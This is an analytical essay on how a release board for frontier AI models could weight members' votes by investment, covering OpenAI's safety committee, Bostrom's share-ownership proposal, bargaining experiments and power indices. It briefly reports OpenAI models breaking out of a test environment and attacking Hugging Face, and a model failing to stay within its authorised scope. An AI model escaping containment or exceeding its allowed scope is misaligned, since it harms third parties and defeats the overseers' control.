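The clearest evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain recounts that, according to Kolter, the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and its requests for more information had led to delays on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback. The committee has evidently used its power, but it's unclear from the testimony when or why it did so, or whether the company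 would have waited anyway.

It is harder to tell who made later decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing of a model called Astra because it might have critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in the company's framework. Under that framework, which dates from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not mention the Foundation committee's power to stop a deployment. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is not publicly known whether managers, the board or the Foundation's committee made that decision.

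Control over releases also leaves out much of the risk, because models can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff had decided how to test and monitor these models without a release vote. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known of the earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Even a release board with perfectly proportional votes would have no say over testing and monitoring if its powers began only when someone proposed a release.

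OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, and reports about their decisions, reveal no operating body that approves frontier releases by votes weighted by investment. One could still exist. The contract behind the OpenAI committee's approval right is private, for example, and investors elsewhere could have private agreements too.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes making share ownership the basis for international influence over AGI. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Bostrom argues that property rights and company law are more robust than a new institution built for AGI would be. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would also have a reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company,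 and rival states would have an alternative to racing against the company.

His main example is a single American company with three classes of shares, all of which receive profits. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and key parties could receive Class C as founder shares. Each country's purchases might be limited, for example to 20%.

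Bostrom says that these numbers are only illustrative and that profits and votes should ideally both be widely distributed. But with such unequal classes, wide ownership doesn't ensure wide influence. If all the other shares are Class A, a holder with 1% of the company in Class C shares has 91% of the votes, and just over 0.1% in Class C is enough for a majority. A 20% limit on shares would not prevent this, so the limit would have to apply to votes. Even then, a government with 20% of the votes could have far more than 20% of the influence if the remaining votes were split among many small shareholders.

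One objection is that buying shares favours the rich. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares the proposal with an American government project by using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, compared with 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

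This comparison is reasonable for profits but much weaker for control, because it treats each share as an equal amount of influence. If one founder held a majority of the votes, everyone else would be powerless in shareholder elections, and the Gini coefficient for this power would be almost 1, worse than for the national project. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in large American companies. He likens them to elected representatives who act for many individuals. The analogy is imperfect, because people who put their pensions in an index fund rarely choose it for its manager's views on AI.

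Anthropic's listing also tests Bostrom's claim that shareholders abroad would have at least some say in how the technology develops. He wrote in June 2025 that the existing situation already roughly approximated his model. Ownership is now closer to that model because the public can buy Anthropic's shares. But a foreign fund that buys them can vote on only three of the seven directors, and the founders can always outvote it. To give investors the influence he describes, companies would have to change their voting rules as well as sell more shares.

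Others may object that the proposal would entrench the founders and early investors of AI companies, who might receive enormous wealth and Class C votes for work that endangered everyone. Governments could tax the profits heavily without abandoning the model, although Bostrom wants them to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes. Taxes would not change how votes are distributed. If the founders' votes were diluted, they might refuse to take part, and the proposal's main advantage is that the people now in charge could plausibly accept it.

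Rival governments may also doubt that shares would protect them. The host government could still restrict exports of the most capable systems. Bostrom concedes that a state such as China might build its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in the American company, but he argues that the investment would weaken its incentive to do so.

The host government also provides a check that doesn't depend on shares. It could ban a product it judged unsafe, and the company could decline to offer one the government would allow, so a release would need the agreement of both. This protects shareholders outside the host country from a reckless company only as far as the host government shares their concerns.

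## Do experiments and working institutions bear the theory out?

When people bargain over a prize in a laboratory, their shares depend mostly on which coalitions can win, as the theory of voting power predicts, but political parties forming a government get shares of cabinet posts that depend mostly on how many seats they hold. A release board would resemble both settings in some ways.

### Three bargaining games

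In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) had 160 University of Nottingham students divide 120 points in groups of three or four. Each student played ten games and earned about £12 in total. The groups and the votes changed from game to game, so nobody could build a reputation. Any member could make a proposal or change it at any time, and the first proposal to get enough votes took effect. A group that ran out of time earned nothing, but all 480 groups reached agreement.

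Each student played one of three games:

- In the veto game, the members have 3, 2 and 2 votes and the quota is 5. The first member needs one of the others, and nothing can pass without it.
- In the symmetric game, the votes are the same but the quota is 4, so any two members can win.
- In the enlarged game, a fourth member joins with one vote and the quota is 5. The first member still needs one of the members with two votes, but those two can now win without it if the new member joins them.

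In *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009) ran the same games, also with 160 students, but used the Baron–Ferejohn procedure. In each of up to 20 rounds, the group voted on a proposal from one randomly chosen member.

The table compares the predictions with the average shares in each student's last four games, when the students had some experience.

| Game and member | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf | Nucleolus | Result, free bargaining | Result, fixed procedure |
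|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, 3 votes | 43% | 67% | 60% | 100% | 76% | 66% |
| Veto, 2 votes | 29% | 17% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| Symmetric, 3 votes | 43% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 39% | 34% |
| Symmetric, 2 votes | 29% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Enlarged, 3 votes | 38% | 42% | 42% | 33% | 57% | 42% |
| Enlarged, 2 votes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 33% | 21% | 26% |
| Enlarged, 1 vote | 13% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 1% | 6% |

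Under the fixed procedure, every share is within two percentage points of the Shapley–Shubik index, but this match may be partly luck. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts that the veto member will get 98% under this procedure, but the veto member got much less because the others held out for more. In the last four games, they rejected 11 of 19 offers of 40 points, although the model implies that they should have accepted as few as 2 points early in the bargaining.

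No index fits the results of free bargaining well. Montero and colleagues statistically rejected every index for the enlarged game, where the largest member got more than any index predicts. The veto member's share was between the Shapley–Shubik index and the nucleolus, and grew with experience. When the veto member and one partner divided everything, the veto member took an average of 77 points in the first game and 98 in the last. A is in a similar position on the four-member board at a quota of 67, where the nucleolus assigns it everything and the Shapley–Shubik index assigns it 58%. These results suggest A could get well over half of a divisible prize, but probably not all of it.

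The nucleolus does worst in the enlarged game. It predicts equal shares for the first three members, but the member with three votes did better than those with two in every independent set of groups in both experiments. It also predicts that the original members will get the same shares in the enlarged game as in the symmetric one. But the largest member's share rose from 39% to 57% under free bargaining and from 34% to 42% under the fixed procedure.

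Political scientists call this the *paradox of new members*. The newcomer's single vote doesn't help the largest member, but once the newcomer has joined and the quota has risen, the two middle members can no longer win as a pair, so they turn to the largest member more often. Drouvelis and colleagues found that the largest member belonged to 63% of the coalitions in which every member was needed in the symmetric game, and 85% in the enlarged one. A consortium that admitted a small member to dilute its largest investor could therefore make that investor stronger.

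Some of the results were unrelated to votes. In the symmetric game with free bargaining, the two members with two votes each were in identical positions, but the one numbered 2 on the screen joined equal-split pairs more than twice as often as the one numbered 3. *Power and preferences* (Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy, 2009) confirms the basic findings with new data and adds that even small changes in members' preferences about their partners shift the shares significantly.

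### Extra votes that don't change who can win

On the four-member board at a quota of 51, B has 25 votes and D has 10, but they are interchangeable. The symmetric game tests whether people in such positions still pay attention to vote counts. Under free bargaining, the member with three votes earned significantly more than the others over all ten games but not over the last four. Under the fixed procedure, that member never earned significantly more and was no more demanding than the others when accepting offers.

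*Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) describes an experiment with a much larger difference in votes than three against two. Two members had 45 votes each and the third had 9, which is almost exactly the four-member board when B and C vote as a bloc. Any two of the three could win. The members divided $30, and each member's chance of having its proposal put to the vote was proportional to its votes. In a comparison game, all three members had 33 votes. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) reports that 24 people played the uneven game, 15 of whom returned for a second session, and 27 played the equal one, 12 of whom returned.

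The experiment tested the Baron–Ferejohn model against *Gamson's law*, William Gamson's 1961 proposal that members of a winning coalition share the gains in proportion to the votes they bring. Under Gamson's law, a proposer with 45 votes should pick the partner with 9 and keep 45/54, or 83%, of the gains. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the proposer keeps two-thirds however many votes it has.

Both predictions were too high. Proposers with 45 votes kept roughly half at first and 55% once experienced, about as much as proposers with 33 votes in the equal game. Experienced proposers also gave a partner with 9 votes about as much as a partner with 45. The number of votes mainly affected who was invited. Experienced players included the smallest member 77% of the time, compared with 47% for the larger members. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts a difference in this direction because the larger members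 propose more often, so the others must choose them less often for all three to have the same expected share.

Fréchette and colleagues then tried a procedure in which members state their demands in turn. They also tried a version that mimicked a party leader's need to share the gains with the party's own members, which should have been the most favorable to Gamson's law. The shares still followed members' ability to form winning coalitions rather than their number of votes.

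### Cabinet posts

The evidence for Gamson's law comes from real coalition governments. Fréchette and colleagues describe a strong regularity across parliamentary democracies, in which each governing party's share of cabinet posts is roughly proportional to the seats it contributes. One study they cite, by Paul Warwick and James Druckman, allowed for differences in the posts' importance and still found rough proportionality.

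Montero cites later work by Cutler and colleagues that compared parties' seats with the smallest whole-number voting weights that produce the same winning coalitions. These weights helped explain which parties entered government, but the parties in government divided posts in line with their seats.

This evidence favours proportionality over the power indices, but only for dividing the gains among the winners. A party outside the government gets no posts, so its average share over many governments also depends on how often it gets in. Suppose the four-member board follows Gamson's law at a quota of 51. Each member gets the most from the winning coalition that includes it and has the fewest votes. For A this is the coalition with D, and for B and C it is B, C and D. D gets the same from either coalition, so suppose each forms half the time.

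| Member | Investment | Share when A and D win | Share when B, C and D win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 82% | 0% | 41% |
| B | 25% | 0% | 45% | 23% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 36% | 18% |
| D | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

D gets nearly twice its share of the investment because it is always on the winning side. The averages are close to the nucleolus, which gives A 40% and the others 20% each, even though the winners divide every prize strictly by votes.

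The regressions that researchers use on cabinet data may also overstate the effect of votes. When Frechette and colleagues ran them on their laboratory results, they found some support for Gamson's law, although the players had hardly responded to votes. They traced most of this apparent support to the rule for choosing proposers. Members with more votes propose more often, and proposers do slightly better than their partners, so these members' larger shares appear to come from their votes.

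A simple calculation suggests that this effect is small. Suppose proposers keep 55%, pick a partner at random and give it 45%. In the game with 45, 45 and 9 votes, a large member then averages 51% of the prize when it is in the coalition, and the small member averages 47%. Under Gamson's law, a large and a small member in coalition would get 83% and 17%. The way governments choose who leads coalition talks usually favours the largest party. This may exaggerate the evidence for proportionality, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

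A more likely reason for the difference between cabinets and laboratories is that the students had no claim to their votes, which the experimenters had assigned at random. Parties win their seats from voters, and party members expect something in return. Investors in a consortium would have paid for their votes, so they too might regard a proportional share as fair. If so, a release board could divide contracts or computing power more closely in line with investment than the experiments suggest.

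### The European Union's budget

Zaporozhets and colleagues tested two of the measures against the money that states received. Each of their 575 observations is one country's share of EU spending in one year between 1976 and 2012. They tried to explain these shares using the country's voting power in the Council of Ministers, its share of the EU's agricultural production, and its income per person relative to the EU average. The last two represent need, since much of the budget goes to farming and to poorer regions.

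| Measure of power | Variation explained, basic model | Variation explained, allowing for enlargements | Change in budget share for each extra percentage point of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 88% | 88% | 0.43 points |
| Nucleolus | 84% | 87% | 0.16 points |

The last column comes from a more elaborate model that suits data on shares and allows for some countries joining later than others. Power and need both mattered. Earlier work by Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén, which used the Shapley–Shubik index, had attributed most of the budget to power. Using the nucleolus instead makes power look less important and need more important.

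There is only thin evidence for Zaporozhets and colleagues' conclusion that the nucleolus performs better than the Shapley–Shubik index in suitable models. In their four comparisons using such models, the nucleolus does better only when they adjust the budget shares for Britain's rebate and similar payments. The Shapley–Shubik index does very slightly better in the other three. The nucleolus also fits small countries poorly. Under the Council's 1973 rule, it gives a quarter of the power to each of the four large members and none to the other five, yet every country in the data received some of the budget every year.

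The most relevant result on whether votes or power matter more is in a footnote. The model explained the budget less well when the countries' shares of the votes replaced the power indices. This suggests that a state's receipts depend on what its votes can achieve and not just on how many it has. The footnote gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The estimates may reflect the size of countries as well as their power. Large countries have more votes, but they also have more farms, roads and poor regions for the EU to fund. The model includes agricultural production but not population, so some of the estimated effect of power could come from having more people.

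An enlargement is a cleaner test because it changes existing members' power without changing their size. When Greece joined in 1981, the existing members kept their votes and the quota rose from 41 to 45. According to Drouvelis and colleagues, the standard power indices predict a gain for Luxembourg, while the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts small gains for the six largest existing members. In Kauppi and Widgrén's data, budget shares rose only for Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. Neither prediction fits, but too much else changed at the time for this to count seriously against either.

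### Why weighted bodies rarely vote

Formal votes are rare at the World Bank, and the IMF's Executive Board tries to reach consensus, according to Forethought's overview of international organisations. The overview also quotes the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, who argued in 1980 that bodies with weighted voting operate with more consensus than others. He thought they had well-defined tasks that did not threaten any member, objective criteria for decisions, and very competent staff. His claim is old and does not rest on statistics.

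This could mean that the weights hardly matter. If members talk until they agree, a small member with a good argument may count for as much as a large one. It could also mean that members bargain knowing who would win a vote, and adjust their proposals in advance so that they don't need to hold one. On the four-member board at a quota of 67, the others would have little reason to call a vote on a release that A opposed. The board could have a record of unanimous decisions even though A had shaped all of them.

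The enlarged game shows that a coalition that rarely forms can still affect the outcome. Under free bargaining, the two middle members and the newcomer formed a winning coalition without the largest member in only 8 of 160 games, and in one of the last 64. Because that coalition was possible, the largest member still had to offer its partners more. It kept about 69 points when it formed a winning pair, compared with 98 by the end of the veto game, where its partners had no alternative.

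States also argue about voting weights as if they matter. Forethought notes that developing countries complain of being underrepresented at the World Bank and the IMF. In 1994, members of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, apparently refused to adopt weighted voting and so lost the United States as a member. Governments may care about their votes partly for prestige, but that seems unlikely to be the only reason.

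The second reading therefore seems more plausible, although consensus itself may still have some influence. If a chair keeps a discussion going until nobody objects, a small member can at least cause delay. How much it can gain from the delay depends on how long the larger members wait before asking for a vote. On a release board, a competitor's approaching launch could make that wait much shorter.

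Weighted bodies can also make their most important decisions without using the weights. At the fusion project ITER, where votes follow contributions, the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, according to Forethought. But the budget, changes in how members share the costs, the choice of Director-General, new members and amendments all require unanimity, so a member that contributes a tenth of the money can block these decisions just as the EU can.

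The weights would matter for any decision that ITER took by simple majority. If the other six members had equal votes, the EU would need only one partner to win, and the six could win without the EU only if they all agreed. The EU would have 71% of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index but 45% by the nucleolus, which is almost exactly its share of the votes. Whether the EU's power is proportional to its contribution therefore depends on the measure and on the type of decision, since under unanimity the EU has only the same veto as every other member.

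Forethought observes that organisations usually apply their strictest voting rules to money, security and amendments. Releasing a powerful model would affect both money and security. Judging by past practice, states would probably be reluctant to let a simple weighted majority decide on a release.

### From these cases to a release board

The experiments involved three or four members, about as many as a small consortium might have. Those members differ from the members of a release board mainly in how often they bargain, what they stand to lose, and whether they know one another.

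A board might decide on only one or two major releases a year, whereas the students played ten games in about an hour and changed their behaviour as they went. In both experiments, 17 of 48 groups divided the points equally among all members in the first game, but only 2 did in the last. Members of a new board might also start with equal divisions and take years to learn how much they could demand. But governments and companies, unlike the students, can hire people to work out their bargaining position before the first meeting.

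The stakes differ in kind as well as in size. A student whose group failed to agree earned nothing from that game, so everyone wanted a deal. On a release board, a member that considers a model dangerous would prefer no deal, and an offer of computing power may not change its mind. The experiments are relevant to how members would divide contracts or access, but they provide little evidence of how members would vote on the risk. They also don't test the Penrose–Banzhaf index as a measure of influence over a yes-or-no decision. The best evidence on that is still Leech's indirect study of British companies.

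The students were also anonymous, whereas members of a consortium would be allies, rivals, customers or suppliers who expect to deal with each other again. Even mild preferences about partners shifted the shares in the experiment by Aleskerov and colleagues, so an alliance between two founders could easily matter more than a few percentage points of votes.

Procedure also affects members' control, and the drafters of a charter can set it. In the enlarged game, with the same votes and quota, the largest member got 57% of the prize when anyone could make an offer at any time and 42% when a computer chose the proposals. If a release board's charter specified the votes but let the chair decide who could make proposals and when, the chair would determine a substantial part of the members' bargaining power.

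## Can the voting rule be set so that power follows stake?

A charter's drafters can choose the votes and the quota, but on a small board these choices produce few distinct rules. Suppose three members have stakes of 50, 30 and 20. If two opposing camps can never both win, only four sets of Shapley–Shubik power values are possible, ignoring which member has which value. The last column adds up the differences between the members' power and their stakes.

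| Rule | Powers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One member is a dictator | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Two members must agree, and the third is powerless | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.40 |
| Any two members can win, or all three must agree | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 |
| One member has a veto and needs either of the others | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.33 |

Kaniovski and Kurz list all eight weighted rules for three members. Three of them let opposing camps both win, but they produce the same powers as rules in the table. Kurz (2012), in *On the inverse power index problem*, conjectures that with three or more members, some rule always keeps the gap at 1/3 or less. If he is right, no stakes among three or more members are harder to match than 50, 30 and 20.

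The number of weighted voting rules to choose from grows quickly with the number of members. Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, count 25 for four members, 1,111 for six and almost a billion for nine.

### Choosing the votes

The *inverse problem* is to find the votes and quota that bring power as close as possible to a target. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* traces it to a 1982 paper by Nurmi and describes it as still not fully solved. For a small board, a computer can try every rule.

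The 25 rules for four members produce eleven different sets of Shapley–Shubik powers. The set closest to the four-member board's stakes is 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12, with a gap of 0.10. The board can reach it if A gives one of its votes to B and the quota is 55.

| Member | Investment | Power with 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes, quota 51 | Power with 44, 26, 20 and 10 votes, quota 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% | 41.7% |
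| B | 25% | 16.7% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 16.7% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 16.7% | 8.3% |

The normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index gives the same figures. No quota can produce them with the original votes, because under the better rule the coalition of B, C and D must win and the coalition of A and D must lose, but both have 55 votes.

This solution works well for influence over a yes-or-no vote but is less reliable for dividing a prize. The new rule has the same winning coalitions as the enlarged game in the Nottingham experiments, where the smallest member got at most 6% of the prize on average. The nucleolus also gives D nothing. The rule also allows a stalemate when A and D vote against B and C, since neither pair can win.

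It is also fragile, because returning a single vote to A undoes it. Kurz shows similar jumps in the early EEC Council. If the Netherlands had received three votes instead of two and the quota had stayed at 12, Belgium's Shapley–Shubik power would have fallen from 15% to 5%, even though its own votes had not changed. A board that reset its votes whenever members invested more would have to search for the best rule each time, and a small investment could change every member's power.

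Some targets can't be reached no matter how many members join. Suppose two partners want to split control 75 to 25 and leave everyone else powerless. On a board of two, the only possible splits are 100 to 0 and 50 to 50. The mathematicians Noga Alon and Paul Edelman proved that if a board adds minor members who together have very little of the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf power, the major members' powers must still be close to a split they could have had on their own. So the partners can get close to 75 to 25 only by giving the minor members a noticeable amount of power, which also misses the target.

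Kurz (2014), in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees*, tightened their result and showed that the gap for this target is at least 1/8 on a board of any size. The true minimum is probably much larger, since his computer searches found no yes-or-no rule for up to eleven members with a gap below 0.378. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the smallest gap is 1/2 on a board of two and 1/3 on other boards of up to fifteen members, but nobody has proved a limit for all larger boards.

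### Choosing the quota

Members may insist that votes equal investment, which leaves only the quota to adjust. For the four-member board, the possibilities are:

| Quota | A | B | C | D | Gap, Shapley–Shubik | Gap, normalised Penrose–Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 56–65 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 66–70 | 58.3% | 25% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
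| 71–75 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 76–80 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 81–90 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 91–100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The four middle columns are Shapley–Shubik powers. No quota matches power to stake as well as moving one vote from A to B does. D has no power when the quota is between 56 and 65.

For larger bodies, a formula gives a good quota directly. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, were designing a rule for the Council of the European Union in which a country's votes would follow the square root of its population. They wanted each country's power to match its votes too. Their quota is

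q* = ½ (1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)),

where each w is a member's share of the votes.

If every member votes by coin toss, the yes votes average half the total, and their standard deviation is half the square root in the formula. The formula therefore puts the quota one standard deviation above the average. With many small members, the possible totals follow a bell curve. A member is decisive when the others' yes votes fall in a range just below the quota whose width equals the member's own votes. Its power is the area under the curve over that range. For every member, the middle of the range is the same distance above the average of the others' yes votes. The curve is almost straight at one standard deviation above the average, so the area, and therefore the member's power, is nearly proportional to its votes.

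For the four-member board, the squared shares sum to 0.315, whose square root is 0.561, so q* is 78%. At that quota, the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf powers are 37.5, 37.5, 12.5 and 12.5%, and the gap is 0.30, worse than the 0.20 at two-thirds. The approximation fails here because the sixteen voting patterns do not form a bell curve. It also requires every member's share to be far smaller than the square root, but A's 45% is close to 56%.

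The formula also fails in an example that Kurz and Napel use to explain the inverse problem. Two partners in a research venture have each contributed a third of the money and three others a ninth each, so they could have 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes. The formula gives a quota of 6.8 votes, so at least seven votes must be in favour, and the gap is 0.31. A quota of six would reduce the gap to 0.12.

To see how typical such failures are, Kurz and Napel tested every set of target powers in steps of one percentage point. They set the votes equal to each target and set the quota at either half the votes or the value given by the formula. They also searched for the best rule when the votes could differ from the target, using random samples of targets and approximate searches for boards of eight or more. The table shows the median gap, measured by the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index.

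| Members | Quota of one half | Formula | Best rule with any votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |

The formula usually improves on a quota of one half, but on a small board, searching for a quota does far better. Where no member dominates, the formula works very well. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* finds that a suitable quota makes power practically equal to votes in an EU Council of 25 members. For the Council's 27 members in 2011, Kurz and Napel report a gap of 0.018 with a quota of one half and 0.0006 with the formula.

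When power is measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, the exact quota tends to matter less on a large board. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) cites a proof by Jelnov and Tauman that if voting weights are drawn uniformly at random, the expected ratio of power to weight approaches 1 as the number of members grows. This is an average over possible boards, so a particular board could still have a large mismatch between power and weight.

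If all the equity carried votes and the other holders were many and small, a 75% quota would give the United States about 52% of the Shapley–Shubik power in the "Intelsat for AGI", equal to its share of the equity. A two-thirds quota would give it 69%. Power matches equity at 75% only by this index, because the US would keep its veto and would therefore get the whole prize under the nucleolus.

### The IMF's threshold

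The most detailed test on a working institution is Petróczy's study of the IMF's Board of Governors, on which all 191 member countries vote. Each country has the same number of basic votes, plus one for every 100,000 units of its financial contribution, which the IMF calls a "quota" and measures in its own unit of account. The threshold, meaning the total needed to pass a decision, is half the votes for most decisions and 85% for some important ones.

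Petróczy calculated every country's normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index at each threshold from 50% to 87% and compared it with the country's share of votes, using three measures. The sum of the differences is smallest at 59%. The Euclidean distance, which gives more weight to large differences, is smallest at 58%. The largest ratio between any country's power and its votes is also smallest at 58%. This third measure detects large proportional errors for small countries, which barely affect the total. At 58%, every country's power is within about 3% of its vote share, in relative terms. The optimal-quota formula gives nearly 61%, which is close considering how much larger the US is than any other member.

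| Threshold | Power of the United States (16.49% of votes) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.26% |
| 58% | 16.93% |
| 85% | 2.90% |

The threshold therefore matters most to the United States. Raising it from 50% to 58% would cut the country's share of power by more than a quarter without taking away any of its votes. Petróczy presents the threshold as easier to change than the votes, which depend on economic data and past agreements. A new threshold may be easier to draft, but the United States would have good reason to resist it.

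At the 85% threshold, the US has the same 2.90% by this measure as Japan, China and Germany, although it alone has enough votes to block a decision that every other country supports. The measure assumes that each country is equally likely to vote for or against, independently of the others. If so, the few coalitions that reach 85% usually do so narrowly, and losing Japan would defeat nearly all of them, just as losing the US would. In practice, a proposal that reached 85% might well have almost everyone's support, and then only the US could stop it. The best threshold of 58% or 59% depends on the same assumption and could be different if countries often voted alike.

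A closer match between power and stake also makes decisions harder to pass. At a 58% threshold, only 26% of possible coalitions win, compared with about half under a simple majority. On the four-member board, the formula's 78% threshold would leave three winning coalitions out of sixteen, compared with eight at 51%. Whether this is desirable depends on what kinds of decisions a board makes.

### Drawing the quota at random

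A board of any size can match expected power to vote share exactly by drawing its quota at random. If every value between 0 and 100% of the votes is equally likely, each member's expected Shapley–Shubik power equals its share of the votes.

To prove this, suppose the members join a coalition in any given order, and those ahead of member i hold a share s of the votes. As Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016) point out in *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, i is pivotal exactly when the quota is above s and no higher than s + wᵢ. That range has length wᵢ, so the random quota falls in it with probability wᵢ. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the average over all orders.

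The board can rule out quotas of half or less and still have average power match stake. A member that is pivotal at a quota of 30% is pivotal at 70% when the order of members is reversed, so low quotas give the same average power as high ones. In the four-member board, averaging each member's Shapley–Shubik power over the fifty whole-number quotas from 51 to 100 gives exactly their stakes of 45, 25, 20 and 10%.

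A similar argument applies to influence, and it avoids the usual objection to coin tossing. However the other members vote, member i is decisive when the quota falls in a range of length wᵢ just above their total. With a quota drawn from the whole range, its chance of being decisive is therefore its share of the votes, even if the others always vote as a bloc. (When the board draws only from above one half, this holds on average, as long as each pattern of the others' votes is as likely as its opposite.)

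Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley discussed random quotas in 1979. Kurz and Napel mention them in a footnote as an easy solution to the inverse problem, but add that such rules "are generally not regarded as satisfactory."

In a safety decision, a quota drawn from the whole range would let D approve a release one time in ten against the wishes of everyone else. The rule would amount to picking a member at random, with chances in proportion to votes, and letting it decide. Drawing only from 51 to 100 prevents this, but a release backed by A and D, with 55 votes, would still pass in one draw out of ten. If they could propose it again after each failure, they would have about a 65% chance of passing it within ten attempts. The charter would need to limit repeat proposals, which might delay a release that had become safer since a failed vote.

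Losing members would also take little comfort from power that matches stake only on average. A board that decided on one or two major releases a year would need decades for power to even out, and it could not take back model weights released on an unlucky draw. It would have to tell the public that the same evidence and votes could have led to the opposite decision.

If members learn the quota before they vote, D knows in two draws out of five that it is powerless, and the others can ignore it. Drawing the quota after the vote keeps every member's vote worth seeking. Even then, a lottery seems better suited to assigning contracts or computing time, where either result is acceptable and many small draws can balance out.

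### Measures that match votes by design

Another approach is to change the measure of power. Kaniovski and Kurz call an index *representation compatible* if its values can always be used as votes without changing which coalitions win. The Shapley–Shubik index fails this test for the four-member board at a quota of 51. It gives A half the power and B, C and D the other half between them, so using these values as votes would give A as many votes as the other three combined. But on the actual board those three can win together, while A cannot win alone.

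Their average weight index passes the test. It averages every set of votes that produces the board's winning coalitions, after scaling each set to add up to 1. At a quota of 51, a set qualifies if B, C and D together outweigh A, and A with any one of them outweighs the other two. The average is 43.75% for A and 18.75% for each of the others. A second index, which also averages over the possible quotas, gives 43% and 19%. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) adds versions that give powerless members nothing, because the original indices could give a dictator's partner a positive share.

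The gap between power and investment is about 0.18 with these indices, compared with 0.23 with the older ones. But the members can still do only what they could do before, and B still has the same power as D. A board could write 43, 19, 19 and 19 votes into its charter and claim a perfect match between votes and power, but the votes would no longer match what the members invested. The new indices also lack the direct meaning of the older ones, because they measure neither a member's chance of being decisive nor the expected result of bargaining. They are more useful for choosing votes that describe a rule accurately than for showing that a rule is fair.

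### Decisions of degree

A release board might decide amounts as well as yes-or-no questions, such as how many months to delay a release, how much to spend on testing or how many outside users to admit to a trial. Kurz accepts that considering only yes-or-no votes oversimplifies several practical applications, and notes that others have studied continuous decisions.

The board could ask each member to state a delay and then take the average, weighted by votes. If A, with 45% of the votes, raised its figure by one month, the average would rise by 0.45 of a month. The same change by D, with 10%, would raise it by 0.10 of a month. Each member's influence is exactly proportional to its investment, whatever figures the others give, and the method needs no lottery.

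It does, however, reward exaggeration. Suppose members A, B, C and D want delays of 2, 4, 6 and 12 months. If all four are honest, the result is 4.3 months. D can bring it closer to 12 by asking for 24, which raises the average to 5.5, and A can respond by asking for no delay. The table shows the outcome if the members know one another's preferences and adjust their figures until nobody can gain by changing its own.

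| Member | Preferred delay | Stated delay, if at most 24 months is allowed | Stated delay, if at most 12 months is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| D | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Weighted average | 4.3 | 6 | 4 |

With a limit of 24 months, C gets exactly the delay it wants, and with a limit of 12 months, B does. Whoever sets the limit therefore affects the result more than most of the members do. Compared with honest averaging, A, the largest investor, does worse under the 24-month limit and slightly better under the 12-month limit.

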